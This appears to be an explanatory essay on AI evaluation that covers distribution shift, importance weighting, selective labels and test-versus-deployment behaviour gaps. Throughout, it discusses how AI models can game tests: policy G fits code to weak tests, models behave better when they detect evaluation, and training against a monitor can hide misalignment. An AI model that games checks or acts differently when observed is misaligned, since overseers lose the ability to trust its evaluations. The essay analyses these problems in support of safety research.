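# Training distribution, deployment distribution and selection pressure in the evaluation of AI systems

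## What the three terms mean, and an example in which they come apart

Evaluating an AI system means setting it tasks, grading its output, and using the grades to predict how it will behave elsewhere. Developers do this before releasing a system, government institutes do it to judge risk, and customers do it to choose between products. The predictions are often poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risks in the world.

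A test score depends on the data used in training (the training distribution), how closely the test resembles later use (the deployment distribution), and what the training process rewarded (the selection pressure). These three are separate, but people talking about AI often confuse them because a new training run usually changes the data and the reward together. An example with two imaginary coding systems will show the difference, after some vocabulary is defined.

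### Parameters, policies and scoring rules

Current AI models are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. What a network computes depends on its parameters, also called weights. These are adjustable numbers, most of which set how strongly one node of the network influences another. A training algorithm sets them by running the model on some examples, measuring how good the outputs are, and shifting the parameters slightly in a direction that should improve such outputs. Each shift is called a training update, and a large model goes through many of them. Bengio and colleagues describe the usual sequence as pre-training followed by post-training. In pre-training, the model is trained on billions or trillions of pieces of text, image or sound and learns general patterns. In post-training, developers refine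 the model, partly by reinforcement learning, which uses positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones.

The values of a model's parameters at a given moment determine how it responds to any input. This mapping from inputs to outputs is called the model's policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A policy usually assigns probabilities to outputs, so the same policy can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point in training. Developers keep many checkpoints, partly as backups and partly to choose among them later.

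A scoring rule turns an output into a number, which may be a loss (lower is better), a reward (higher is better) or a grade. It might compare a predicted word with the real one, collect a human rater's opinion, or run code against tests. Such rules seldom cover everything their designers care about. For example, a test suite checks only some of the requirements in a program's specification, as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a theoretical paper without new model experiments. Wahi writes *R*(*x*, *y*) for the reward developers intend for output *y* on task *x*, and *R̂*(*x*, *y*) for the proxy they compute. Averaging each over the tasks gives a policy's true score *J* and its measured score *Ĵ*, and the proxy gap is *Ĵ* − *J*.

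### Three distributions

The training distribution consists of the inputs and situations a model encounters while its parameters are changing, together with their frequencies. The deployment distribution consists of what people and other programs ask of the system in real use, and how often. The evaluation distribution is the one from which test items are drawn, and it may match neither training nor deployment. A coding test might contain only short, tidy exercises, although the model trained on whole software projects and its users mostly want help with old, badly documented company code. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution on which developers trained or tested a model and the one it later encounters. Two distributions can contain the same tasks and still differ, because one has a larger share of hard ones.

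The habit of quoting a score without naming a distribution comes from an assumption made in much of statistical learning theory, that training and test items are independent draws from a single source (abbreviated i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"). If that holds, there is only one distribution, and a good average on fresh test items is evidence of a good average on all later ones. Departures from the assumption came to be called "shift". They are normal for a general-purpose system, because strangers use it for purposes that nobody listed beforehand.

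"Training" and "deployment" also imply differences beyond the inputs. The online essay *Breaking down the training deployment dichotomy* says people usually assume that parameters change in training and stay fixed in deployment, that mistakes do less harm in training, and that only in training is the model in a sandbox (an environment sealed off from the outside world). These features don't have to occur together. A company can keep updating a model that customers already use. WebGPT, a system that answered questions with the help of a web browser, was trained without a sandbox. And a model that improves during reinforcement learning reaches situations that its earlier versions never reached, so its training distribution shifts without anyone changing the data. One commenter on the essay argues for a separate testing phase, in which parameters are fixed and testers deliberately choose inputs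 that differ from those in training.

### Selection pressure

Selection pressure is the degree to which a process keeps or strengthens some parameter settings over others because of how they behave. The idea comes from biology, and *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave machine learning an influential vocabulary for it. The paper describes learning as a search through possible parameter settings. It calls the search algorithm the "base optimizer" and the criterion by which that algorithm selects between possible systems the "base objective". Hubinger and colleagues compare this process to evolution, though they do not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for genetic fitness, but most organisms are not trying to achieve anything.

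Training applies selection pressure one update at a time. When a behaviour leads to reward, the update strengthens whatever in the parameters produced it.

Developers then choose among the models that training has produced. In the reward-model experiments in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), the experimenters divided each training run into ten segments, picked the segment with the lowest loss on a set of examples reserved for that choice, and reported the loss on a separate test split. The reported figure is a held-out evaluation, meaning a test whose items and results have influenced neither training nor the choice among models. Ordinary development separates testing from model selection less strictly. Bengio and colleagues describe developers who alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications, so the test results influence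 which model they choose.

Selection of this kind works only if the criterion gives information about later behaviour. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves this for one procedure, which ranks ensemble members by their reward on a validation set, keeps the best few and lets them vote. If validation reward is independent of the members' answers on new inputs, the vote of the selected members has the same distribution as a vote of unselected ones.

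Selection continues through release and reuse after the developer has finished. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a customer who gives the next job to the copy of an agent that completed the last one, and a platform that cuts off a copy that breaks a rule. A model's outputs can also be reused as training data. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the teacher's habits pass to the student. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated an extreme case over 300 generations, training each new generation on only the top 5% of generated samples, ranked by a utility score. The samples grew less varied, and larger sample sizes slowed the loss of variety but did not prevent it.

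The behaviour that any of these processes favours depends on both the scoring rule and the distribution. An update can respond only to behaviour on inputs that occurred, and only through the scores the rule gave that behaviour. In Wahi's notation, training pushes up the average score *R̂* over tasks from the training distribution.

A mathematical model by Brennan and colleagues shows how strongly the rule for rewarding actions can affect which policy survives. Copies of an agent choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct, and in each generation only the copies that took the rewarded action reproduce. In a sandbox whose automatic scorer checks only task completion, the policy of always completing the task outgrows every other. In a setting where humans reward conduct in one generation out of five, the same policy's whole line dies out at the first such generation, which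 is on average the fifth. This result assumes that all copies face the same verdict in a given generation. If each copy received an independent verdict, always completing the task would again be the best policy.

### Policy H and policy G

Suppose a developer trains a system to write code. Each task comes with a description of what the code should do and with tests, which are small programs that run the code and check some of the results. The tests catch every wrong solution on well-tested tasks, but on weakly tested tasks they check so little that wrong code can pass. For example, the tests for a function that calculates postage might try only three parcels, so code that just returns the three expected prices would pass.

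Policy H solves 80% of tasks correctly, whether their tests are strong or weak, and its wrong solutions fail the tests. Policy G does the same on tasks with strong tests. On tasks with weak tests, G writes code that only fits the tests, so its code always passes but is never correct.

In training, 90% of the tasks are well tested and 10% weakly tested, and the developer rewards passed tests. H passes the tests on 80% of tasks, and G on 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 100% = 82%, so training favours G by two percentage points. In deployment, the two kinds of task are equally common, and users want code that works. H produces working code on 80% of tasks, and G on 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 0% = 40%.

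G's score has fallen 42 points, from 82% to 40%, although its parameters have not changed. Changing the scoring rule and the mix one at a time shows how much of the fall comes from each. Grading G by true correctness instead of passed tests, with the training mix unchanged, gives 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72%, so 10 points come from the scoring rule. Then changing the mix from 90/10 to 50/50, while still grading by correctness, lowers the score from 72% to 40%, so the other 32 points come from the mix.

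| Weakly tested tasks | Scoring rule | H | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (training mix) | tests passed | 80% | 82% |
| 10% (training mix) | true correctness | 80% | 72% |
| 50% (deployment mix) | tests passed | 80% | 90% |
| 50% (deployment mix) | true correctness | 80% | 40% |

The split into 10 and 32 points holds only if the scoring rule changes before the mix. If the mix changes first, G gains 8 points, from 82 to 90, and then loses 50 when the rule changes. The total fall is still 42 points. The two causes interact because the effect of a flaw in the grading is proportional to the number of tasks on which it can show. G's proxy gap is 10 points on the training mix and 50 on the deployment mix. Anyone who asks how much of a fall is due to distribution shift therefore has to specify which scoring rule is held fixed.

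A developer who hears of G's 40% might reasonably decide to make the training tasks more like real use. If the reward stays the same, this makes matters worse, because G's lead over H in passed tests grows from two points to ten (90% against 80% on the deployment mix). Scoring by true correctness on the old, unrepresentative mix puts H ahead, with 80% against G's 72%. If *w* is the share of weakly tested tasks, G leads by 20*w* points under passed tests and trails by 80*w* points under correctness. In this example, which policy is ahead depends on the scoring rule, and the size of its lead depends on the mix. At *w* = 0 the policies tie under either rule, so training or testing on such tasks could not favour one over the other. This is a case of underspecification, where several policies look equally good but differ elsewhere.

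Using representative tasks in an evaluation does not correct for a bad grader. By the same arithmetic, an evaluation graded by passed tests would rank G above H by a wider margin with exactly the deployment mix of tasks than with the training mix.

Selection pressures at different levels can also conflict. Training updates favour G, and so does a developer who compares checkpoints by passed tests. Users who find out which code works will see that G's works 40% of the time, against 80% for the alternative, and leave. Users who also rely on the tests will see pass rates of 90% against 80% and stay. An online essay, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describes a similar conflict inside AI companies, where developers inspect models with signals that were not used in training and so push against behaviour that the training reward favoured. According to the essay, developers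 who inspect models repeatedly may end up training a model to behave well in evaluations, or raising its evaluation awareness (its recognition that it is probably being tested).

The example assumes that H's mistakes always fail the tests, which may be wrong. If a share *q* of its mistakes on weakly tested tasks passes, G's lead under passed tests is 20*w*(1 − *q*). At *q* = 1 the lead is zero, since both policies pass every weakly tested task. There is selection pressure towards G only if the tests are strict enough to fail some ordinary mistakes but lax enough to pass code written to fit the tests. Wahi makes the related point about proxies in general that adding the same constant to every output's reward makes all the scores wrong but doesn't change the ranking.

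Real tests do let wrong code through. SWE-bench is a benchmark that asks systems to fix reported faults in open-source software. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) checked patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and estimated that 11.0% of them were incorrect, which inflated the success rates of the systems under study by 6.4 points on average. The tests had missed the faulty branches of the code. This is good evidence that patches can pass without being correct, but not that anything had selected for such patches. They may be ordinary mistakes that happened to pass, like H's at a high *q*. Wahi reports a case closer to G, in which an optimization procedure revised a system's written instructions. The share of the system's explanations that an automated judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the new instructions adopted the judge's preferred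 vocabulary. The system's precision at its actual job, identifying defects, did not change.

Pressure towards G does not guarantee G either, because an update can strengthen only behaviour that occurs. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models never try some of the tricks that would have earned reward in reinforcement learning, and so finish training without them.

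### Survival and aims

Even if training does produce G, it doesn't follow that G wants to pass tests or wants reward, because the selection pressure depended only on G's outputs, not on what produced them. Similarly, in the model of Brennan and colleagues, selection acts on what an agent does, whatever objectives its builders gave it. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system was optimized for from what the system itself optimizes for, if it optimizes for anything. In their example, a designer searched through possible shapes for a bottle cap that keeps water in. The resulting cap keeps water in, but it doesn't optimize for anything itself.

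Even where a trained system does pursue something, its success in training may leave open what. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward whenever it reaches a door. All the doors in training are red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn identical rewards, until they meet a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. The scoring rule in this story is faultless, unlike the one that favoured G, and the trouble lies entirely in the training distribution. (Competent pursuit of the red objects would be goal misgeneralisation.)

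The follow-up essay *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* applies the point to systems that exploit flaws in their reward. One system might do so because it seeks reward, another because it has a long-term aim and behaves as training demands in order to reach deployment, and a third because it learned a patchwork of habits that happened to be rewarded. These systems can behave the same way in training and radically differently in deployment. G's 82% score in training is consistent with several of these explanations. G may have learned a narrow habit of fitting code to thin tests, or it may pursue a high grade by any available route. On a task with no tests, the habit would not apply, so G might simply do what H does, whereas a system pursuing grades might look for another way to please whoever reads the code.

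## What a test score can and cannot identify: formal results

Anyone who uses a test score to predict behaviour infers the average score on the deployment distribution from the average score on the evaluation distribution. Let *s*(*x*) be a policy's average score on input *x*, and let *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) be the probabilities of *x* in the test and in deployment. The test estimates Σ *p*(*x*)*s*(*x*), but the user wants to know Σ *q*(*x*)*s*(*x*). A larger test gives a more precise estimate of the test average but does not reduce the difference between the two averages.

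Statisticians treat this as a problem of identification. Data identify a quantity, under stated assumptions, if any two situations that satisfy the assumptions and would produce the same data must also have the same value of that quantity. One can therefore prove that a score cannot identify a property by describing two policies that earn the same score but differ in that property. Because the policies can be imaginary, the proof shows that inferring the property from the score is invalid without further assumptions, but it doesn't show whether any real model resembles the worse policy.

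### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Whether a test average can be corrected depends on what has changed between test and deployment. In an email filter, for example, *x* is the text of an email and *y* is whether it is spam.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same (*q*(*x*) ≠ *p*(*x*), while *q*(*y*|*x*) = *p*(*y*|*x*)). A company that opens a Dutch office gets more email in Dutch, but any given email is as likely to be spam as before. Under label shift, the mix of answers changes but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before (*q*(*y*) ≠ *p*(*y*), while *q*(*x*|*y*) = *p*(*x*|*y*)). This happens if spammers send more of the same spam. Under concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes (*q*(*y*|*x*) ≠ *p*(*y*|*x*)), for example because the company decides to count newsletters as spam.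 Label shift usually changes *q*(*y*|*x*) too, so the taxonomy in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) reserves the term concept shift for cases where either the mix of inputs or the mix of answers stays fixed.

Suppose the word "prize" occurs in 40% of spam and 2% of other email. If spam is 10% of all email, then 69% of the emails containing the word are spam (0.040 out of 0.058). If label shift raises the share of spam to 50%, the figure is 95% (0.20 out of 0.21).

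Someone who sees the new emails but doesn't know which are spam cannot tell which shift has happened. They see only that the share of emails containing "prize" has risen from 5.8% to 21%. A filter that blocks all the emails containing "prize" is right 69% of the time, as before, if this is covariate shift, and 95% of the time if it is label shift. Unlabelled data from deployment are therefore useful only with an assumption about the kind of shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers.

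With language models, the usual assumption is covariate shift. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) assumes that, for a fixed model and a fixed scoring rule, the expected score depends only on the distribution of prompts. This is true if *x* is the whole input, including the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and any files or tool results. It can fail if *x* is only a category such as "coding questions", because the questions in it may have become harder.

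*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) also studies a form of covariate shift, between the prompts used in instruction fine-tuning (a stage of post-training) and the prompts that users later send. This shift can help explain why a model does well or badly on particular inputs. But only the evaluation and deployment distributions matter for predicting the model's average score in deployment from a test. If the test items are a random sample of what users will send, the model's average score on them is a good estimate, however different the training data were.

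### Importance weighting and overlap

Under covariate shift, *s*(*x*) is the same in the test and in deployment, so the test data can be made to yield the deployment average. Multiplying and dividing each term by *p*(*x*) gives

Σ *q*(*x*)*s*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*x*) · [*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)] · *s*(*x*).

The right-hand side is an average over the test distribution, with each score multiplied by an importance weight *w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), so inputs that are more common in deployment than in the test count for more. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) derives the same identity for losses and calls it "a classic trick".

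Suppose a translation system is right on 90% of everyday letters and 50% of medical leaflets. The test is 80% letters and 20% leaflets, so the average score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%. A hospital plans to use the system on a mix of 30% letters and 70% leaflets. Each document type's weight is its share at the hospital divided by its share in the test, which is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for letters and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for leaflets. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.375 × 90 + 0.2 × 3.5 × 50 = 62%. This is the accuracy the hospital should expect, calculated without running a new test.

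Now suppose the test had only letters. The score would be 90%, and the weight for leaflets would be 0.7/0, which is undefined. The deployment average would be 27% plus 0.7 times the unknown score on leaflets, so it could be anything from 27% to 97%. Testing more letters would not narrow that range. Importance weighting therefore needs overlap, which means *p*(*x*) must be greater than zero wherever *q*(*x*) is. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026), which constructs deployment-weighted scores for language models, assumes both overlap and covariate shift.

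Even when overlap holds, a test can contain too few examples of some inputs to give a reliable estimate. If a test of 100 items has 98 letters and 2 leaflets, each leaflet gets a weight of 0.7/0.02 = 35, and a single leaflet moves the estimate by 35 percentage points depending on whether the system translates it correctly. When training on weighted examples, developers commonly address this problem by raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1, as *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes. A power of 0 applies no correction and a power of 1 applies the full correction, while values in between give more stability but leave some bias.

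The weights are also usually unknown. With a handful of task types, one can count how often each occurs, but with free text, someone has to estimate how probable each prompt is under both distributions. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* does this with two trained models, one for each set of prompts, to predict a language model's score on a new coding benchmark without running any of its code on the new tasks. Errors in either trained model carry over into the prediction.

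Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts a number on the cost of thin overlap. Suppose that some region of inputs makes up a share *ε* of the test distribution but a share *δ* of the deployment distribution, as with a self-driving car that was tested almost entirely on dry roads and then sold to someone who lives in snow. Compare a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically outside the region and completely differently inside it, where its average loss is higher by *L*. If none of *m* random test inputs falls in the region, which has probability (1 − *ε*)^*m*, the tester has seen the same evidence from both models, even though their deployment losses differ by *δL*. From this Srivastava proves that any method of estimating deployment loss has, for at least one of the two models, an expected error of at least

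(*δL*/4)(1 − *ε*)^*m*.

With *δ* = 1, *L* = 0.8, *ε* = 0.001 and 100 tests, the bound is about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reaching the region once takes 1,000 tests on average, and by Srivastava's calculation 2,996 tests give a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. The factor of 1/4 understates the tester's error, since at *ε* = 0 the best available guess is halfway between the two losses, which is wrong by *δL*/2.

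This result assumes that the tester samples at random and has no data from deployment, but a tester who thinks of snow can choose to drive in snow. The proof also constructs its unsafe model to be as hard to detect as possible, so it does not show how often training produces such models.

### Selective labels

All this assumes that the tester can find out the right answer for every test item. A bank finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it lends them the money, and a hospital finds out whether a patient's blood level is abnormal only if a doctor orders the test. In this situation, called the selective labels problem, outcomes are available only for cases that an earlier decision let through. Weighting those cases to resemble the new population can still give a wrong estimate, because the cases may not represent the old population either.

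Suppose a hospital's patients are half old and half young, and a diagnostic model is wrong about 40% of the old patients and 10% of the young ones. Doctors order a blood test, which shows whether the model was right, for 20% of the old patients and 80% of the young. Among the tested patients, the model's error rate is 16%. At a second hospital, where 90% of patients are old, its error rate would be 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 10 = 37%. Correcting the 16% only for the doctors' choices gives 25%, the true error rate at the first hospital. Correcting it only for the difference in age between the hospitals gives 31%.

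Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, prove that under four assumptions the data do identify the error rate at the second hospital, even though nobody has yet observed any outcomes there. The evaluator needs the characteristics *x* of patients at both hospitals, plus the outcomes that happen to be available at the first. The assumptions are:

- Among patients at the first hospital with the same *x*, whether the outcome was observed is unrelated to what the outcome was.
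- Patients with the same *x* have the same distribution of outcomes at both hospitals, which is covariate shift again.
- Every kind of patient at the first hospital has some chance, bounded away from zero, of having their outcome observed.
- The ratio *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) is bounded, so that no kind of patient at the second hospital is missing or vanishingly rare at the first.

Let *e*(*x*) be the probability that a patient with characteristics *x* at the first hospital has an observed outcome. The error rate at the second hospital is then the average, over all patients at the first, of

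[*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)] × [*D*/*e*(*x*)] × loss,

where *D* is 1 if the outcome was observed and 0 if not. In the example, an old patient with an observed outcome gets a weight of 1.8/0.2 = 9 and a young one 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Patients with observed outcomes are 10% old and 40% young as shares of the whole hospital, so the estimate is 0.1 × 9 × 40 + 0.4 × 0.25 × 10 = 37%, as it should be.

The proof starts from the average loss at the second hospital for each *x*. By the covariate shift assumption, this equals the average loss for the same *x* at the first hospital. By the assumption about observation, it also equals the average loss among patients there whose outcomes are known, which the evaluator can estimate. The other two assumptions ensure that the formula never divides by zero. The patients with known outcomes are in effect the test distribution, so the overlap condition applies to them rather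 than to all patients at the first hospital.

Ulichney and Coston point out that researchers cannot directly test the first two assumptions using observable data. If doctors order tests for patients who look ill in ways that the records do not capture, the first assumption is false, and no one can tell from the records. Ulichney and Coston also ran simulations that broke one assumption at a time. When a hidden factor affected both the testing and the outcome, or when the relation between *x* and the outcome differed between populations, every estimator they tried, including their own, became increasingly biased.

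When the assumptions hold, correcting for both problems helps. Ulichney and Coston used records from eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. They trained a model on data from one hospital and estimated its error at three others with different patients. In one set of experiments, the patients were real but the outcomes and testing decisions were simulated, so the true error was known. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals, while methods that corrected for only one of the problems could be badly off. Its advantage in root-mean-square error was less clear, and at one hospital the uncertainty was too large to rank the methods. Ulichney and Coston also used real laboratory results, but the true error is unknown for patients who weren't tested, so those results show only that the methods disagree.

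Ulichney and Coston suggest extending the method to language models, whose developers often get feedback on only some of the answers, but they have not tried this. The first assumption looks doubtful for language models, since people may be more likely to rate a bad answer than a good answer to the same question.

### The Evaluation Differential

The hospital's patients did not behave differently because someone was studying the model, and neither did the model. A language model's input may contain signs of whether it is in a test, and its behaviour may depend on them. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define a quantity to measure this. They separate the task *x* from its context *c*, which covers the instructions, the tools and any cues about the setting. For some behaviour of interest, let *T*(*x*) be the policy's expected score on task *x*, averaged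 over test-like contexts, and let *U*(*x*) be its expected score on the same task averaged over contexts that resemble real use. The Evaluation Differential on that task is

ED(*x*) = *T*(*x*) − *U*(*x*),

and the Evaluation Differential for a set of tasks is the average of ED(*x*) over them. If a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time in test-like contexts and 70% of the time in ordinary ones, its ED for refusal is 25 percentage points. A model has no single ED, because the difference may be large for one behaviour and zero for another.

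The scoring rule has to stay the same across contexts. If an automated judge is stricter about answers that come with benchmark formatting, the same answers will get different scores and the model will appear to behave differently when it does not. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore require that a given answer to a given task receive the same score in either kind of context, unless the context is part of what is being scored. They do not require that the model recognise the test in any sense, because ED measures a difference in behaviour regardless of its cause.

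They then prove that an average score over both kinds of context cannot identify ED. Suppose a test draws half its contexts from the test-like kind and half from the deployment-like kind, with no context belonging to both, and reports only the overall average. One policy scores 1 in every test-like context and 0 in every deployment-like one. Another scores 1/2 everywhere. Both average 1/2, but the first has an ED of 1 and the second has an ED of 0. Running the test more often would give a more precise estimate of the average, but it would not distinguish the two policies.

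The proof depends on averaging the scores from the two halves. If the tester reported them separately, one policy would score 1 and 0 and the other 1/2 and 1/2, which would distinguish them. In practice the problem is often worse, because a benchmark may contain only test-like contexts. A policy that scores 1 everywhere then gets the same result as one that scores 1 in tests and 0 in deployment, and separate reporting does not help because there is no deployment score to report.

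Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish ED from distribution shift because the task stays the same and only the response changes. Whether the two differ depends on what counts as the input *x*. If *x* is the task alone, the policy responds differently to the same input. If *x* also includes the context, the policy has not changed, but the context was rare or missing in the test, which is covariate shift with poor overlap. The usual remedy is then to test in contexts that overlap with real use.

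That remedy may not be available. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of competitive benchmarks and specially built safety scenarios. Such a task may exist only as a test, so nobody can construct a convincing version of it in ordinary use, and ED is then undetermined. A tester may also build a "deployment-like" context that people find convincing but that still contains a cue the model responds to. The proof shows only that two such policies can exist. Experiments are needed to find out whether current models have a large ED.

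Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, reaches a more general conclusion about alignment, meaning whether a system follows the intended norms in all circumstances. A finite test covers only some possible interactions. If policies can respond to cues about the test, and the set of possible policies is rich enough, then good behaviour in the test is compatible with a class of policies that differ outside it. Some of these policies are merely fragile, because they depend by accident on some regularity of the tests, while others use the cues to pursue different objectives in different settings. The test cannot distinguish between these two kinds, but it can still reveal failures and rule out every policy that would have behaved differently in it.

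### How far behaviour can differ between test and use

The results on ED show that a model can behave completely differently in a test and in use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves an upper limit on this difference. The limit depends on how much the input reveals about whether the model is being tested or used. The paper calls these two situations regimes, and the clues that distinguish them regime leakage.

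Let *R* be the regime, either evaluation or deployment, and let *Z* be everything the model receives in the course of an interaction. The mutual information *I*(*Z*; *R*) measures how much *Z* reveals about *R*. It is zero if inputs in the two regimes are statistically identical. If the regimes are equally likely beforehand, it is at most ln 2, about 0.69, which it reaches when every input gives the regime away. For losses between 0 and *B*, the theorem is

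|average loss in evaluation − average loss in deployment| ≤ *B* √(2*I*(*Z*; *R*)).

The proof assumes that the regime can affect the model's action only through *Z*, so the action cannot carry more information about the regime than *Z* does. If the regimes are equally likely, a standard inequality then implies that the probability of any set of actions differs between them by at most √(2*I*). Since the loss from any action is between 0 and *B*, the average losses differ by at most *B*√(2*I*).

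The limit can be loose, as the translation example shows. Suppose that the test and the hospital differ only in the share of letters, which is 80% in the test and 30% in the hospital. If the two regimes are equally likely, the mutual information is about 0.13, and the theorem limits the difference in error rates to 51 percentage points. The largest possible difference is 50 points, for a system that gets every letter right and every leaflet wrong. The actual difference was 20 points. When the mutual information is above 0.5, the limit exceeds *B* and excludes nothing.

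This example also shows that leakage can occur without anything like recognising a test. Leaflets are more common in the hospital, so a leaflet is evidence of deployment, but the system does badly on leaflets simply because it lacks the skill they require. *I*(*Z*; *R*) includes information from ordinary differences in the mix of tasks as well as from any telltale formatting. It can also build up over a long interaction. If one message carries 0.01 units of information about the regime, the limit is about 14% of *B*. Ten such messages can carry up to 0.1 units, which raises the limit to 45%.

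The theorem needs one assumption that its statement leaves out. Santos-Grueiro allows the loss to depend on the regime as well as the action, but the proof uses a single loss function for both. Suppose a model always runs the same command, which deletes a database. In a sandbox this costs nothing, and in a real company it costs *B*. The input might reveal nothing about the regime, so that the theorem's limit is zero, and yet the losses differ by *B*. The limit therefore applies to differences in what the model does, and only if the same action counts as equally bad in both places. (The appendix also derives a limit twice as large and drops the factor of 2 as a matter of convention. For losses between 0 and *B* under one loss function, the smaller limit is correct.)

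Even with that assumption, high leakage does not show that a model behaves differently in tests, because a policy whose behavior doesn't depend on the clues has no gap, however obvious the clues are. Low leakage would be more informative because it would rule out a large gap, but Santos-Grueiro notes that *I*(*Z*; *R*) is generally intractable for long interactions. He instead trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the regime from a model's internal activations, while training the model to make the probe fail.

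One of his experiments shows that a probe's failure does not prove the information is absent. The two "regimes" were kinds of user, a scientist and a flat-earther, and the unwanted behaviour was telling the flat-earther that the Earth is flat. In a model from the Qwen family, the probe's accuracy fell to about chance at roughly half the maximum pressure against it. The model kept agreeing with the flat-earther until the pressure was close to the maximum, so it must still have had access to information that the probe could not detect.

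## Using a test to choose models and using it to train them

The formal results on identification assume that the policy would have been the same if nobody had run the test. But when developers use test results to choose a checkpoint, abandon a training run or reward a model, the test becomes a selection pressure. The policy that reaches users then depends partly on the test, including its mistakes.

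A developer can keep a test out of training and use it only to accept or reject finished models, or put it into the loss or the reward so that every update pushes the model towards passing. Matt MacDermott argued in March 2025 that these two uses are very different, even though both favour models that pass. The online essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises his argument in a survey of the wider debate.

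### Retraining until a model passes

MacDermott imagines developers with a list of ideas for training an AI, only 10% of which produce an aligned model. They have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. They pick an idea at random, train a model, and test it after training. If the model fails, they discard it and try another idea.

Of 100 models trained this way, 10 are aligned and 90 are not. Nine of the aligned models pass, and so do nine of the misaligned ones, so a model that passes has an even chance of being aligned. In the notation of Bayes' rule,

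P(aligned | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.09/0.18 = 50%.

Only 18% of attempts pass, so the developers need an average of 1/0.18 ≈ 5.6 trainings to get a passing model. A company that can afford only two trainings has a 67% chance (0.82²) of ending up with no passing model.

Now suppose the developers instead add a term to the loss that penalizes failing the test. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, meaning that a small change to the parameters of any misaligned model that fails would make it pass but leave it misaligned. Training would probably make that change. The 81 misaligned models that would have failed now pass, so nearly all the models pass and the chance that a passing model is aligned returns to 10%. The 50% follows mathematically from the set-up, but the 10% depends on MacDermott's guess about the path training would take.

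He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker, and who each test for French by asking for a translation of one sentence. Alice stops strangers in the street and asks them, so the first to succeed probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster with the sentence and the prize. Whoever reads it first can look up the translation, so Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than any other passer-by.

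The guess of 10% assumes that the penalty never makes a misaligned model aligned. Suppose instead that it aligns a share *c* of the 81 models that would have failed, and the rest only learn to pass. Then 10 + 81*c* of the 100 models are aligned, which equals 50 when *c* is about 49%. Above that, training against the test is more likely to produce an aligned model than retraining until a model passes, and it takes one training run instead of 5.6. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often a penalty fixes the behaviour rather than just hiding it.

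### Objections to the 50%

MacDermott's calculation treats each attempt as an independent draw, but training ideas may succeed or fail together because they come from the same research community and often differ only in details. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. Developers who retrain until something passes will then get a passing model either way, and it will be aligned 10% of the time, so the test has not improved their odds. The probability that the passing model is aligned depends on how many models failed before it. It is 50%, as before, if the first model passes, 10% if the first fails and the second passes, and about 1% if the first two fail and the third passes. Developers who ignore their failures will be far too confident in the model that finally passes. The reply is that the extreme case is unlikely, because some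 ideas will probably fail even if alignment turns out to be easy, and a test helps whenever some ideas work and others do not.

The starting numbers may also be too generous. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds go from 1:99 to 2:99, and a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned. MacDermott accepts this. He suggests that several independent tests could together be as good as one very good test, which is true, but developers would have to train many models to get one that passes every test. If each test passes 80% of aligned models and 40% of misaligned ones, seven independent tests would raise the probability from 1% to 56%, but only about one model in 270 would pass them all.

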